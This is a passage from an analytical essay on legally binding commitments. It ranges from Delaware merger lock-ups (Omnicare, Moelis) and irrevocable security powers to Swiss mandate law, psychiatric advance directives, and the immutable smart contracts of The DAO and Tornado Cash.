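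Justice Steele joined him and added that courts should not discourage "precommitment strategies" that two companies have bargained over. He objected to punishing careful, disinterested directors for failing to obtain a clause the other side had refused to give.

A hypothetical example illustrates Veasey's argument about Genesis. If the board refuses the lock-up, Genesis either leaves and the shares become worthless, or stays and a bidding contest raises the price to $3.50. Accepting the lock-up gives the shareholders a certain $1.60, so refusing is better on average if the chance that Genesis will stay is above 46 per cent ($1.60 divided by $3.50). If the contest would raise the price to $5.50, the threshold falls to 29 per cent. The directors had to guess that chance before midnight, and the dissenters thought judges should respect an honest guess.

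Genesis raised its offer to $3.50 after losing the lock-up, which suggests that it might have stayed without it. Laster accordingly treats Genesis's "best and final" offer in July as a negotiating position. But the higher offer is fairly weak evidence, because by December Genesis had spent money on the deal and was deciding whether to leave a contest it had already entered.

Omnicare offered NCS's shareholders nothing until it suspected that a competitor was about to buy the company. The shareholders probably would not have received $5.50 a share without Genesis's bid, which Genesis made expecting a lock-up that the court then refused to enforce. The next bidder in Genesis's position will know that a Delaware court may do the same to it, and may decide not to bid.

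### Committing one's own votes and other people's money

As shareholders, Outcalt and Shaw could sell their shares at any price or vote against a good offer because they disliked the bidder, but as directors, they and their two colleagues had to act for all the shareholders.

At the time of the appeal, the Genesis merger was worth $1.90 a share less than Omnicare's offer. It would therefore have cost Outcalt and Shaw about $9.2 million, and the other shareholders, who had not agreed to anything, about $35.9 million. People are normally free to make a promise that may cost them $9.2 million, but a promise whose cost falls mostly on others needs more justification, especially if those others rely on the people making it.

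Veasey's reply, that a majority's vote always binds the minority, is a strong one. If Outcalt and Shaw had validly voted for the merger at a meeting on 28 July, Omnicare's later bid would have come too late. The court's majority therefore had to identify something the directors had done, beyond what the two men did with their own votes.

The directors were responsible for the force-the-vote clause and the missing fiduciary out, because only the company could agree to those terms. Laster identifies another act by the directors that the court could have relied on. Under section 203 of Delaware's company statute, someone who gains control of more than 15 per cent of a company's votes, even through a voting agreement, generally cannot merge with the company for three years unless the board approved in advance. Genesis was about to obtain 65 per cent, so Outcalt and Shaw could not have locked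 up the merger without the board's help. NCS's directors gave their approval on 28 July, just before the two men signed.

The board could have allowed the voting agreements and still insisted on a fiduciary out. Outcalt and Shaw would then have remained bound for as long as the Genesis agreement lasted, but the directors could have ended it. The agreement already contained a $6 million termination fee, which came to about 25 cents a share, or 46 cents if NCS also had to pay the maximum $5 million of Genesis's expenses. A rival offering $3.50 a share against Genesis's $1.60 could easily have covered that amount.

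The court accepted reasonable protections of this kind because they make backing out more expensive but still possible, much as damages do for an owner who dismisses his broker early.

### Bargaining with one's hands tied

Laster defends the rule against complete lock-ups as a commitment that helps directors bargain. Genesis demanded a complete lock-up, and NCS was too weak to refuse. If the law prevents directors from granting one, a buyer gains nothing by demanding it. The rule takes away a power that directors are likely to use badly under pressure, and Laster compares it to party guests handing over their car keys when they arrive because they may not make a sensible decision later.

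He also disputes that sellers get better prices by offering certainty. In his example, a buyer says a house is worth at most $250,000 to him, although he would pay up to $290,000. The owner offers to commit irrevocably for $260,000. If the buyer accepts, the owner has gained $10,000 but doesn't know that he could have had another $30,000. The possibility of a rival buyer would put more pressure on the first one to reveal what he is willing to pay.

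Laster draws here on Brian Quinn, a law professor who surveyed research on auctions and bargaining. Quinn argued that an additional bidder is usually worth more to a seller than greater skill in negotiating with existing bidders. Buyers who can obtain a lock-up may start with a lower offer, then raise it slightly in return for the lock-up. Laster also cites studies that found higher initial prices in deals that let the seller look for other buyers after signing than in deals where the seller had looked beforehand and then agreed to stop.

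The argument is strongest when the buyer will keep negotiating without a guaranteed deal. If a company's only bidder would rather leave, forbidding the guarantee doesn't help the company, and its directors would be better off with the power to agree to one. Veasey thought NCS was in that position. Laster doubts it because NCS's finances had improved, its search for buyers was two years old, and Omnicare had already offered nearly twice as much. He also thinks that few boards could have resisted lock-ups if the court had allowed this one, since any buyer can say it fears being outbid and will leave without a lock-up. If a company had no majority shareholder, a buyer might have asked it to create one by issuing new shares.

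That last possibility supports a firm rule better than the NCS facts do. Judges can assess an unusual rescue individually, but they would find it harder to tell genuine ultimatums from routine ones once every law firm knew what to write in the minutes.

### Competing bids as a check on directors

Firer and Libson (2023), in *Out with Fiduciary Out?*, find the existing defences of *Omnicare* inadequate but support the rule for a different reason. They argue that shareholders usually cannot tell whether directors have obtained a good price, because it is expensive to find out what a company is worth to each possible buyer. Directors may also be thinking about their next jobs, or may just want to finish the sale. A rival bid gives shareholders information they could not easily get themselves, but nobody has a reason to spend money preparing one if a signed merger agreement rules out any other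 buyer.

NCS's shareholders would have found it hard to know in July that $1.60 was too little for shares that had recently sold for less than 50 cents. They learned this from Omnicare's $3.50 offer. Omnicare made that offer despite the lock-up, but it was also suing to have the lock-up removed.

Firer and Libson's explanation would change the scope of the rule. Directors and managers who will have no role in the merged company, and nothing else to gain from the deal, could lock it up completely. In other cases, a court could stop a locked-up merger even if no rival had appeared. Later Delaware decisions have treated the absence of a rival as a reason for leniency, but Firer and Libson think it makes the problem worse, because the lock-up may have deterred rivals.

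The proposed exemption is less convincing. A director who expects to leave has no new job to protect, but he may still want to "get the transaction over with", as Firer and Libson themselves put it. He also has less reason to worry about his reputation with shareholders he will never face again, so his decisions still need to be checked.

### Voting immediately after signing

After *Omnicare*, deal lawyers found a simpler way to make shareholder approval certain when a few people hold most of the votes. The board signs the merger agreement, and those shareholders approve it by written consent immediately afterward, without a meeting. This leaves little time before approval for a better offer that could require the directors to reconsider.

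The Court of Chancery considered this method in *Optima International of Miami v. WCI Steel* (2008). According to the law firm Milbank (2008), WCI was a struggling steel company with 28 shareholders, two of whom controlled a majority of the votes. Its bankers had approached 22 possible buyers, and only Severstal and Optima remained by April. WCI signed with Severstal, and its majority holders promptly gave their written consent. Vice Chancellor Lamb refused to stop the merger. The Delaware Supreme Court had reversed his decision for NCS six years earlier, and Firer and Libson quote his remark that *Omnicare* was of "questionable continued vitality".

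Voting is legally different from promising to vote. Shareholders who sign a written consent use their judgement on the information they have that day. Outcalt and Shaw gave up their ability to use it months later, when the information might have changed, and the NCS board promised to hold the vote whatever happened in between. But this difference matters little to minority shareholders, who would have lost the better offer just the same if Outcalt and Shaw had been able to approve the Genesis merger by written consent five minutes after the board signed.

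Firer and Libson would therefore also apply the *Omnicare* rule to immediate consents. Their conclusion follows if the rule's purpose is to let rival bidders test the price the directors agreed to, since no rival can make a bid in five minutes. It fits less well with Holland's concern about directors who promise to ignore their future duties, because once the shareholders have validly approved the merger, they have already made the decision that the directors were supposed to advise them on and protect them in making.

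### The founder's vetoes at Moelis & Company

The lock-up at NCS would have lasted a few months and covered one decision, whereas the investment bank Moelis & Company had an agreement with its founder that restricted most of the board's important decisions for years. Ken Moelis took the bank public in 2014 but kept 96.8 per cent of the votes through a special class of shares, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). The agreement required the board to get his approval before taking major steps.

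The vetoes may have seemed unnecessary, since Moelis could choose the directors anyway with 96.8 per cent of the votes, but a veto in a contract lasts for as long as the contract provides, even if the shareholder sells shares and loses votes. A veto also lets him stop the board from making a decision, whereas control over elections lets him replace the directors if he dislikes what they decide. They remain responsible for the decision until he does.

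A pension fund that had bought shares in November 2014 sued in March 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026), the fund relied on section 141(a) of the company statute, which puts a company's business under the management of its board. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery, with Laster again the judge, ruled for the fund. It held that the agreement was invalid on its face, so the fund did not have to show that Moelis had ever misused a veto.

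Moelis could have obtained similar vetoes through the company's charter. The objection was to putting them in a private contract, which needs only the directors' agreement. Shareholders vote on changes to a charter, and anyone thinking of buying shares can expect to find the limits on the board there. Neff, Gerber and colleagues say in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* that the decision cast doubt on thousands of similar contracts.

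The Delaware legislature responded later in 2024 by adding section 122(18) to the statute. This section allows a company to contract with present or future shareholders to restrict its own actions or to seek their approval first, even if the charter contains no such restriction. It did not apply to pending lawsuits, so the *Moelis* appeal continued under the old law.

On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed Laster's decision without deciding whether the agreement had been valid. As Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* (2026) explains, Laster had treated the vetoes as void, so shareholders could challenge them at any time. The Supreme Court held that they were at most voidable, so they took effect unless someone successfully challenged them, and a shareholder could lose the right to object by waiting too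 long. The claim arose in 2014, and the court borrowed the three-year limit for comparable legal claims, according to HSF Kramer (2026). The fund had therefore sued years too late. The reversal also spared the company a $6 million legal bill.

The decision makes such agreements harder to challenge as they age. Investors who object to a veto in principle need to sue soon after the company grants it, possibly before it has done any harm. A claim that a founder misused a veto on a particular occasion would presumably have its own time limit.

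Section 122(18) also leaves room for the argument that succeeded in *Omnicare*, because it gives a company the power to make these contracts but does not relieve directors of their duties when they agree to one. Delaware's statute had expressly allowed force-the-vote clauses since 1998, but Holland still refused to enforce NCS's because the directors had combined it with the voting agreements and kept no right to withdraw from the merger agreement.

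## Why the law lets people bind themselves, and where it refuses

The Delaware Supreme Court would not let NCS's directors promise to ignore their future duties, yet courts regularly hold borrowers to powers they would like to withdraw. Almost any other principal may cancel a power he has given, but a borrower generally cannot cancel his lender's power of sale. Four main reasons support this rule, though none is enough by itself: the lender paid for the power, damages are worthless if the borrower is insolvent, the borrower gets better terms if lenders can rely on him, and the power is more like the lender's property than a service to the borrower.

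### Payment and insolvency

The fact that a holder gave something in return for a power explains why a principal who revokes it should owe the holder something, but not why a court should keep the power in force instead of awarding money. A borrower who grants a power of sale in return for a loan should not be able to keep the money and cancel the power. But nearly everyone who holds a contractual promise gave something for it. The dismissed broker had agreed to look for a buyer, and the man who bought the gullible millionaire's power of attorney had paid £100.

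The borrower's possible insolvency is part of the reason for giving the lender an irrevocable power, because a judgment against someone with no money is worth little. But a judgment would be worth just as little to the broker, the borrower's suppliers and his employees. If that were enough to justify an irrevocable power, all of them should have one, and they would be no better off because there would still be too little property to pay everyone. Insolvency therefore doesn't explain why the lender should get security when other creditors don't. She has a claim to it because she refused to lend without it and, where the law requires registration, because the other creditors could have found out about it.

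Insolvency does not explain all the cases either. Herbert Haft's salary was easy to value, and Allen's reasons for upholding the proxy did not include any fear that damages would go unpaid.

### What a believable promise is worth

Textbooks list the right to sue and the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) explained why anyone would want the second. It is a burden once a dispute has begun, but nobody would lend to a company that creditors could not take to court. Schelling called the right to be sued "the power to accept a commitment".

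The right to be sued does not help a contractor who has no assets to pay damages and cannot be imprisoned for debt. As Schelling observed, such a contractor may be unable to make a bargain that both sides want. A power over a particular asset can solve this problem, because the holder need not rely on the contractor's other assets or continued goodwill.

Suppose a lender advances 100 to a borrower who has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting. For simplicity there is no other interest, so she only needs to get 100 back on average. She breaks even when:

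0.9 × repayment + 0.1 × recovery on default = 100

A lender who lends 100 with a 10 percent chance of default must get back 100 on average to break even. If she has an enforceable power of sale and recovers 80 on default, she needs a repayment of 102.22 from a borrower who doesn't default. If the borrower can revoke the power and she recovers only 20, she needs 108.89. The enforceable power therefore saves the borrower 6.67 when he repays.

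But this saving is not all a net gain. The borrower repays nine times out of ten, so he saves 6 on average. In the tenth case the power lets the lender recover 60 more, which also averages 6 per loan. Whether the power makes anyone better off overall depends on where that 60 would otherwise have gone.

Some of it might have been wasted on delay and legal fees while the property lost value. In that case the power prevents a real loss, and the borrower benefits through cheaper credit.

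Alternatively, the borrower might have kept the 60 by revoking the power and hiding the property. On average he gains nothing from being free to do this, because the lender charges him for it in advance. That freedom may also stop him from borrowing. Suppose he needs the 100 for a project that will bring in 105 if it succeeds and leave property worth 80 if it fails. The project is worth 102.50 on average, so it should go ahead. With an enforceable power, he can repay 102.22 and keep 2.78 if it succeeds. Without one, the lender would need a repayment of 108.89 on success, which is more than the project can earn, so she refuses the loan.

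The 60 might also have gone to the borrower's other creditors, in which case the power merely transfers it from them to the lender. A bank or a large supplier can charge more for this risk, but a pedestrian injured by the borrower's van cannot. English law gives such people some protection when a lender has a floating charge, a security over a company's changing stock and cash. A liquidator must set aside part of that property for unsecured creditors, up to £800,000 for charges created since April 2020.

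The power may also make default less likely, since the borrower has more to lose. If the chance of default fell from 10 to 5 per cent, the break-even repayment would fall to 101.05. The lender can also infer from a borrower's willingness to grant the power that he is less likely to default. Suppose she offers a discount of 6.67 to anyone who grants it, and that without it a borrower who defaults would keep the extra 60. A borrower with a 2 per cent chance of default should accept, because granting the power costs him only 1.20 on average, but one with a 20 per cent chance should refuse, because it costs him 12.

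Much of Schelling's essay deals with commitments that produce no such benefit. In one example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. He can now truthfully say that he won't pay more. If this works, he gains at the seller's expense and the house is worth no more than before. If the seller has meanwhile bound himself to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale, although both men wanted one.

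Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, distinguished commitments that support exchange, which he thought generally efficient, from threats made to pre-empt an advantage, which he thought commonly antisocial. A lender's power usually supports exchange, because the borrower grants it to get the loan. The lock-up in *Omnicare* supported exchange by persuading Genesis to sign, but it also pre-empted a rival by keeping Omnicare from competing.

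### Property and service

A man who sells his warehouse cannot take it back just because he has changed his mind, and few people would say this unjustly restricts his freedom. He gives up less by granting a creditor an irrevocable power to sell it only if he defaults, so if he can make the sale, there is little reason to forbid him to grant the power. The UK Supreme Court has explained that courts are unwilling to prolong an ordinary agency because of the personal loyalty it involves. That loyalty is absent or reduced here, and the power does not require him to go on working with anyone.

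Allen described a security interest as "a property right in identified property" that a contract creates to protect the secured party. Because the property is identified, a lender with a power over the warehouse cannot spend the owner's wages or sign other contracts in his name. Once she has sold the warehouse, she must return anything above the debt. The gullible millionaire had handed over the management of all his affairs. The more of a person's life a power covers, the more it resembles submission to someone else's control rather than a sale of property.

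This argument is partly circular, since one reason for calling a power "proprietary" is that its grantor cannot revoke it. Property rights also affect people who never agreed to them, including later buyers and other creditors, so calling the power property makes it more important that these people can find out about it. The argument does little to justify Herbert Haft's proxy, because a wish to remain chief executive is not property in any ordinary sense, and because separating votes from ownership also creates problems.

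### Redemption, fair sale and the bankruptcy stay

A borrower who grants an irrevocable power of sale can still end it by paying the debt. English courts do not let him give up this right to redeem the property as a term of the loan. In *Samuel v. Jarrah Timber* (1904), a company borrowed £5,000 on the security of £30,000 of its debenture stock, a form of company debt. The same agreement gave the lender an option to buy the stock. The House of Lords held the option void because it would have prevented the company from repaying the loan and recovering its security. Some of the judges were reluctant, since two businesses had made the bargain freely.

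The law lets a borrower give up the power to revoke but not the right to redeem, because revocation would leave the lender without her security, whereas redemption gives her the money it secured. If borrowers could waive the right to redeem in advance, many lenders would insist that they do. Schelling saw a similar benefit in the secret ballot. A voter who cannot prove how he voted has trouble selling his vote, but this also protects him from threats.

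The holder must also use the power properly. An English lender cannot sell to herself, as Hunt's document would have allowed him to do, and must take reasonable care to get a proper price. In *Cuckmere Brick v. Mutual Finance* (1971), a lender advertised building land for auction without mentioning that it had planning permission for 100 flats. The land sold for £44,000, but the borrowers said it should have sold for £75,000. The Court of Appeal held the lender liable for whatever loss its carelessness had caused. In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code requires a secured lender who sells goods or shares to do so in a commercially reasonable way, and a borrower cannot waive that protection in advance.

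Sometimes a court overrules the lender's choice of when to sell. In *Palk v. Mortgage Services Funding* (1993), a couple owed about £358,000 on their house and had found a buyer at £283,000. The lender wanted to let the house and wait for prices to recover, although the debt would have grown by about £30,000 a year even after subtracting the rent. The Court of Appeal allowed the sale.

Bankruptcy can also suspend the power. In the United States, a lender held up by the automatic stay can ask the court to lift it, for example if the property is losing value and the borrower offers nothing to make up for the loss. When an English company enters administration, a lender generally needs the administrator's consent or the court's permission to enforce her security. She keeps the security but has to wait while the administrator tries to rescue the business or arrange a better sale.

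Lenders will charge for these restrictions. If the restrictions reduced the recovery in the earlier example from 80 to 70, the break-even repayment would rise from 102.22 to 103.33. The borrower would pay 1.11 more in exchange for protection against a hasty or careless sale, but he would still pay 5.56 less than if he could revoke the power.

The protections are also incomplete. In *Horsham Properties v. Clark* (2008), a couple missed mortgage payments, and receivers appointed by the lender sold their house at auction without a court order. The High Court upheld the sale. Parliament had allowed judges to give home owners more time when a lender claimed possession, but here the buyer was claiming possession, so the rule did not apply. A principal who cannot revoke a power may still have good grounds for stopping its use, but those grounds may not help much if the holder can act before a court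 hears the principal.

### Switzerland's article 404

Swiss law is much less willing to let a client give up the freedom to dismiss an agent. Article 404 of the Swiss Code of Obligations, as translated in droit-bilingue.ch's *Code des obligations*, lets either party end a mandate (a contract to perform services or manage someone's affairs) "at any time". A party who does so at an "inopportune juncture" must compensate the other. Article 34, as given in droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act of 30 March 1911* (1911), likewise makes void a principal's advance waiver of the right to revoke someone's authority to represent him.

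The Swiss Federal Supreme Court has treated article 404 as mandatory since 1933, so the parties cannot exclude or restrict it. According to *Änderung des Obligationenrechts (Auftragsrecht)* (2016), the Swiss federal government's explanatory report on a proposed reform, the court reasoned that a mandate depends on personal trust and that there is no point in preserving the contract once that trust has gone. The court refused to limit the rule to unpaid or highly personal services, because the text made no such distinction and judges would have had to draw one case by case. The rule therefore covers contracts with doctors and lawyers, and also many IT and property-management contracts between large companies.

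Swiss law also limits compensation more than English or American law does. Suppose a software firm agrees to run a retailer's computer systems for five years, spends 300,000 francs on preparations and expects a profit of 200,000 francs a year. After one year the retailer leaves for a cheaper supplier. An English or American court could award the firm about 800,000 francs for four years' lost profit, less anything the firm could earn by using its staff elsewhere. In Switzerland the firm can recover what it spent on preparations that are now useless, but not the lost profit on the contract. It can claim lost profit only on other work that it can prove it turned down to take this contract. A penalty clause for the full 800,000 francs would be invalid above the amount of these losses.

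Many Swiss lawyers think this rule unsuitable for commercial contracts. The Swiss federal government noted that large companies often avoid it by choosing foreign law and agreeing to arbitration, and that some cantonal courts classify commercial contracts in ways that avoid article 404. It also pointed out that trust can be a reason against sudden termination. A patient relies on the surgeon not to resign in the middle of an operation, and a climber relies on the guide not to resign halfway up a mountain. The cantonal court in St Gallen nevertheless followed the established rule in *Entscheid Kantonsgericht, 09.10.2012* (2012), leaving any change to the Federal Supreme Court or parliament.

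Buff and von der Crone, in *Zwingende Natur von Art. 404 OR*, defend the mandatory rule with an argument that depends less on trust. The parties to a mandate often cannot specify in advance what good performance will require. A client who hires a lawyer for a lawsuit does not know what the other side will do, and the lawyer cannot promise to win. If the relationship goes badly, a court will struggle to say what the lawyer should have done or what it would have been worth, so the freedom to leave protects the client when a claim for breach would not. Buff and von der Crone still wanted parliament to clarify which agreements could protect a party's investments.

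This argument is convincing for lawyers and doctors, but less so for a company that has agreed to a detailed list of services at fixed prices. For such contracts, one Swiss proposal would have separated the power to end a mandate from the right to do so, much as English and American law does. The retailer could still have left after a year, but it would have owed full damages if it had promised to stay for five. This seems better than forcing two companies to keep working together, and it would have met most of the software firm's objection.

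The Swiss federal government proposed a broader change, following a motion that Luc Barthassat had introduced in parliament in 2011. Draft article 404a, in the government's *Obligationenrecht (Auftragsrecht)* (2016), would have let the parties exclude or restrict the right to end a mandate, but not in standard terms, which one party usually imposes on the other. The Social Democrats (SP Schweiz) agreed in principle that large commercial service contracts needed more security, in their *Vernehmlassung zur Anpassung des Auftragsrechts (Art. 404 OR)* (2016). The business federation economiesuisse also supported greater freedom in principle in its *Vernehmlassung zur Änderung des Obligationenrechts (OR)*, although some of its members saw no need for change.

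Most respondents to the government's consultation opposed the reform. They feared that it would leave the weaker party with less protection (Zumofen, 2024, *Adapter le droit du mandat et l'art. 404 CO au XXIe siècle*). The lower house dropped the motion without discussion in September 2018, and the upper house did the same in March 2019.

Even under the draft, a patient could not have bound herself to a doctor, because Article 27 of the Swiss Civil Code forbids people to give up their freedom or restrict it excessively. In the Swiss federal government's view, she could have left the doctor regardless of what her contract said, and either party to a long-term contract could have ended it for a sufficiently serious reason.

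Swiss lenders do not need an irrevocable mandate for security because they can take a pledge or mortgage, which gives them a right in the property itself. Under article 405, as translated by droit-bilingue.ch, the parties can agree that a mandate will survive the client's death, but they cannot stop him from ending it while he is alive. In Marshall's decision in *Hunt*, by contrast, the borrower could not revoke the power, but it ended when he died.

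### Psychiatric self-binding directives

Some patients want to make a commitment they cannot later withdraw. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder has had two manic episodes. Each time she stopped sleeping, gave away her savings and refused treatment because she felt perfectly well. After recovering, she writes a document asking her doctors to admit and treat her if this happens again, even if she objects. This is a self-binding directive, sometimes called a Ulysses contract after the Greek hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens.

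Unlike a power given as security, the directive does not protect a debt or a title. The doctors have not lent her anything, and committing herself does not get her better terms from them. She makes the directive for her own benefit, and she is also the one who will want to revoke it a few months later.

The Netherlands has had legislation on such directives since 2008. Under the Compulsory Mental Health Care Act, which replaced the earlier law in 2020, a person aged 16 or over who can reasonably assess her own interests can draw one up with the clinician responsible for her care. The document describes when she should receive compulsory care and what that care should be. She can withdraw it while she can still assess her interests, but an objection she makes after losing that ability does not cancel it.

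Even after she signs, a judge must authorise the compulsory care, and its purpose must be to prevent serious harm, which can include serious financial loss. Washington State lets a person decide in advance whether she can revoke her directive while she is incapacitated. She can agree in advance to a hospital stay of no more than 14 days.

Supporters argue that a directive respects the woman's autonomy. She has experienced the illness twice and has calmly decided that she wants treatment. Her later refusal may be a symptom of the illness. Without a directive, doctors may have to wait until she is in enough danger to justify ordinary compulsory treatment, and by then she may have lost her savings or her job. If they will eventually treat her against her will, she may reasonably prefer earlier treatment that she has chosen herself.

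Opponents also appeal to autonomy, since she is now refusing and will be the one in a locked ward. She may have a good reason to refuse that she did not foresee, such as a side effect of the drug she chose. If she still understands what she is refusing, the directive lets her past decision override a competent present one. Medical law does not normally permit this, so a patient who agrees to an operation on Monday can refuse it on Tuesday.

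The directive is much easier to justify if she no longer understands the decision, but someone then has to determine that she does not. Doctors may be too quick to conclude that a patient who disagrees with them lacks capacity. A borrower can end a lender's power by repaying the loan and can prove it with a receipt, but a patient who has recovered must persuade others that her judgement is sound, and they may be the people treating her against her will.

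The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities took a stricter position in 2014, saying that the person who writes an advance directive should decide when it takes effect, and that this should not depend on a finding that she lacks mental capacity. But the Committee also opposed forced psychiatric treatment, so its support for advance directives does not readily extend to one that asks doctors to override the writer's later refusal.

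There is little evidence on whether binding directives improve patients' lives. Trials of ordinary advance plans cannot settle the question, because those plans record a patient's wishes but let her change her mind later.

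## The DAO and Tornado Cash: software that nobody can switch off

A lender's power of sale is irrevocable because a court will give no effect to the borrower's attempt to cancel it. An immutable contract produces a similar result without a court. It is a program that nobody, including its author, can alter or stop, and it runs on a blockchain, a ledger copied across thousands of independent computers. A borrower's letter of revocation would not affect the program, which has no instruction that responds to one. In 2016 an investment fund called The DAO lost about $50 million through a program of this kind. In 2022 the U.S. government imposed sanctions on another set of these programs, Tornado Cash, and a court had to decide whether a program that nobody controls can be anyone's property.

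### Administrator keys

Programmers call programs on a blockchain smart contracts, although many are not legally contracts. A smart contract can hold digital money and pay it out when a condition is met. For example, a borrower deposits 10 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a program that will pay it to his lender unless he repays his loan in ether by 1 June. On 31 May he repays by bank transfer instead, and the lender accepts the money. This discharges the debt, so an ordinary power given as security would end. But the program cannot detect a bank transfer, so it pays the lender the 10 ether the next day. A court can order her to return it, but that is little help to the borrower if she has disappeared.

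An administrator key would avoid this problem. The key is a secret number that works like a password, and whoever has it can pause the program, change its rules or move the money, depending on what the author allowed. If the author keeps the key but promises not to use it, he has the power to intervene but not the right, like the owner who appointed a broker "irrevocably". He can give up the power as well by transferring the administrator's role to an address for which nobody has a key, so that nobody can transfer it back.

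| | Lender's power of sale | Program with an administrator key | Immutable contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower changes his mind | Power continues | Program runs unless the key holder stops it | Program runs |
| Borrower repays in a way the program cannot detect | Power ends | Key holder can stop the program | Program runs |
| Court orders a halt | Lender must obey | Key holder must obey | Nobody can carry out the order |

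An author has to decide early whether to keep control of the software. A common way to keep it is to have a fixed program pass every request to a second one, which the administrator can replace. (Programmers call the first program a "proxy", but this has nothing to do with shareholders' votes.) Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* points out that an author who leaves this feature out at the start can never add it.

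### What The DAO's investors delegated

The DAO took its name from "decentralized autonomous organization", a body whose members make decisions through smart contracts instead of a board. A German start-up, Slock.it, wrote most of the code. In April and May 2016 investors paid in about 12 million ether, then worth some $150 million, and received tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund. The program held the ether and counted the votes, and it was designed to pay the winning projects.

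The investors had no directors to appoint or dismiss. A few volunteers, called curators, could keep a project off the list of those eligible for payment, but they could not freeze the fund. Under the website's terms, the code would prevail over any description of it in words. Investors had therefore entrusted their money to the program and, on the face of the terms, had also let its code determine what they had agreed to.

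A holder who disagreed with the others could leave by moving his share of the ether into a new fund with the same code. The program mistakenly paid him before it reduced his balance. An attacker could receive the payment through his own program, which would then request the same payment again. Because his balance had not yet changed, The DAO would pay again. Someone with 100 ether who collected thirty payments this way would receive 3,000 ether.

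On 17 June 2016 somebody used this flaw to take about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund.

### Why nobody could halt the withdrawals

People watched the ether leave on the public ledger, but The DAO had no administrator key with which to stop it. Slock.it could write a corrected program, but the token holders would have had to vote to move the money into it, and a vote took two weeks. Researchers had warned of weaknesses in the code in late May, and Slock.it had proposed suspending new projects until it could fix them. A company with a board could have acted on those warnings in time, but The DAO's voting procedure was too slow.

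The same rigidity delayed the attacker. He had moved the ether into a new fund that ran the same code, which kept him from withdrawing it for 27 days. In the meantime, volunteers used his method to move most of the remaining ether out of reach of imitators.

An anonymous letter, which may not have come from the attacker, claimed that he had taken the ether lawfully, because the code allowed it and the code was the agreement. That argument fails the reasonable-person test that Allen applied in *Haft*, because no reasonable investor would have understood the right to leave with his own share as a right to leave with everyone else's. But a judge who rejected the argument would still have needed someone to order to return the ether. Nobody had identified the attacker, and no one else could make the program return it.

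### Changing the ledger

Ethereum's developers first proposed that the computers processing transactions should refuse any that moved The DAO's ether. They abandoned this plan when researchers found it would let attackers overload the network at almost no cost. They then proposed a hard fork, a change to Ethereum's rules that takes effect only for people who install the new software. On 20 July 2016 the new software moved the ether to another contract, where investors could exchange every 100 tokens for one ether. This changed the record of who held the money but left The DAO's code as it was.

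An immutable contract is therefore only as permanent as the ledger it runs on. The DAO's investors could not stop the program, but the people who ran Ethereum could agree to change the ledger to undo the theft.

Ethereum had no charter or other settled procedure for deciding who could vote on a fork, how many votes were enough or who would hear an appeal. In *Omnicare*, by contrast, everyone knew how many votes the merger needed and who could cast them. In an informal online poll, more than 85 per cent of the ether voted was in favour of the fork, but the holders of most ether did not take part. The outcome depended on which software the operators of the network's computers installed and which version the exchanges agreed to trade.

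The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* describes an ideological battle over the change, and credits it with establishing Ethereum's "social layer", the collective human decisions that the software depends on. Opponents thought that a ledger people could rewrite for a sympathetic victim was no better than a bank's. Some of them kept running the old software, which resulted in two ledgers. On the old one, now called Ethereum Classic, the attacker still had his 3.6 million coins, although they were worth much less.

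The investors in The DAO were fortunate that they held a large part of all the ether in existence, that many of Ethereum's leading developers supported them, and that the 27-day delay left time to act. Users of a digital wallet made by the company Parity were less fortunate. In November 2017, someone accidentally took control of a program that their wallets depended on and destroyed it, freezing more than 500,000 ether. Nobody had stolen the ether and its owners were easy to identify, but when ether holders voted on a rescue in 2018, most votes were against it. A court that had ordered relief in the first case would have had to explain why it refused relief in the second, whereas the Ethereum community did not have to give reasons.

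### How Tornado Cash's developers gave up control

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that lets people make private payments on Ethereum. Its developers, who included Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov, released it in 2019. Some people had lawful reasons to use it. For example, Tyler Almeida wanted to donate money to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. But the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation, used it to launder stolen money.

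The central contracts, called pools, held users' deposits. At first the developers could change these contracts, but in 2020 they gave up this power in what they called a "trusted setup ceremony", with more than 1,100 participants. At least twenty contracts, including the pools, became immutable. The developers left some other parts changeable, such as a register of intermediaries whom users could pay to help with withdrawals. They also created a token whose holders could vote on new projects and optional features, but not on the pools.

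The U.S. Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list on 8 August 2022 and replaced the listing with a broader one in November, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. Americans could no longer use the pools without a licence. Almeida and five other users sued, lost in a Texas district court, and appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas.

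### Why the pools were not property

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows the President to block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Judge Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, held that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally exclude others from it. Nobody could exclude anyone from the pools, so even the developers could not have kept the Lazarus Group out.

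OFAC's regulations list powers of attorney, mortgages and "other rights in the nature of security" as examples of property, so a power given as security would probably qualify. The giver cannot revoke it, but its holder can use it, release it or obey an order not to use it. Willett's distinction is thus between irrevocable authority of this kind and a process like the pools, which had no holder and belonged to nobody.

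The Treasury argued that the pools were nonetheless contracts, which the list also covers. The district court had compared them to a vending machine, whose owner offers a drink to anyone who puts in a coin. Willett replied that the owner of a vending machine can restock it, change the price or unplug it. A contract needs at least two parties, and a user of the pools had only software on the other side. He also rejected the argument that the pools were services, because the word "service" implies human effort, and he thought they were more like tools.

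Willett said that if the developers had ever made the public an offer, they revoked it when they made the pools immutable. After that they could no longer perform or break a promise, so it makes sense to say that they were not parties to any later transaction. But it is odd to call this a revocation, which normally means withdrawing an offer. The term obscures the fact that the immutable pools would go on giving users exactly what the supposed offer had promised.

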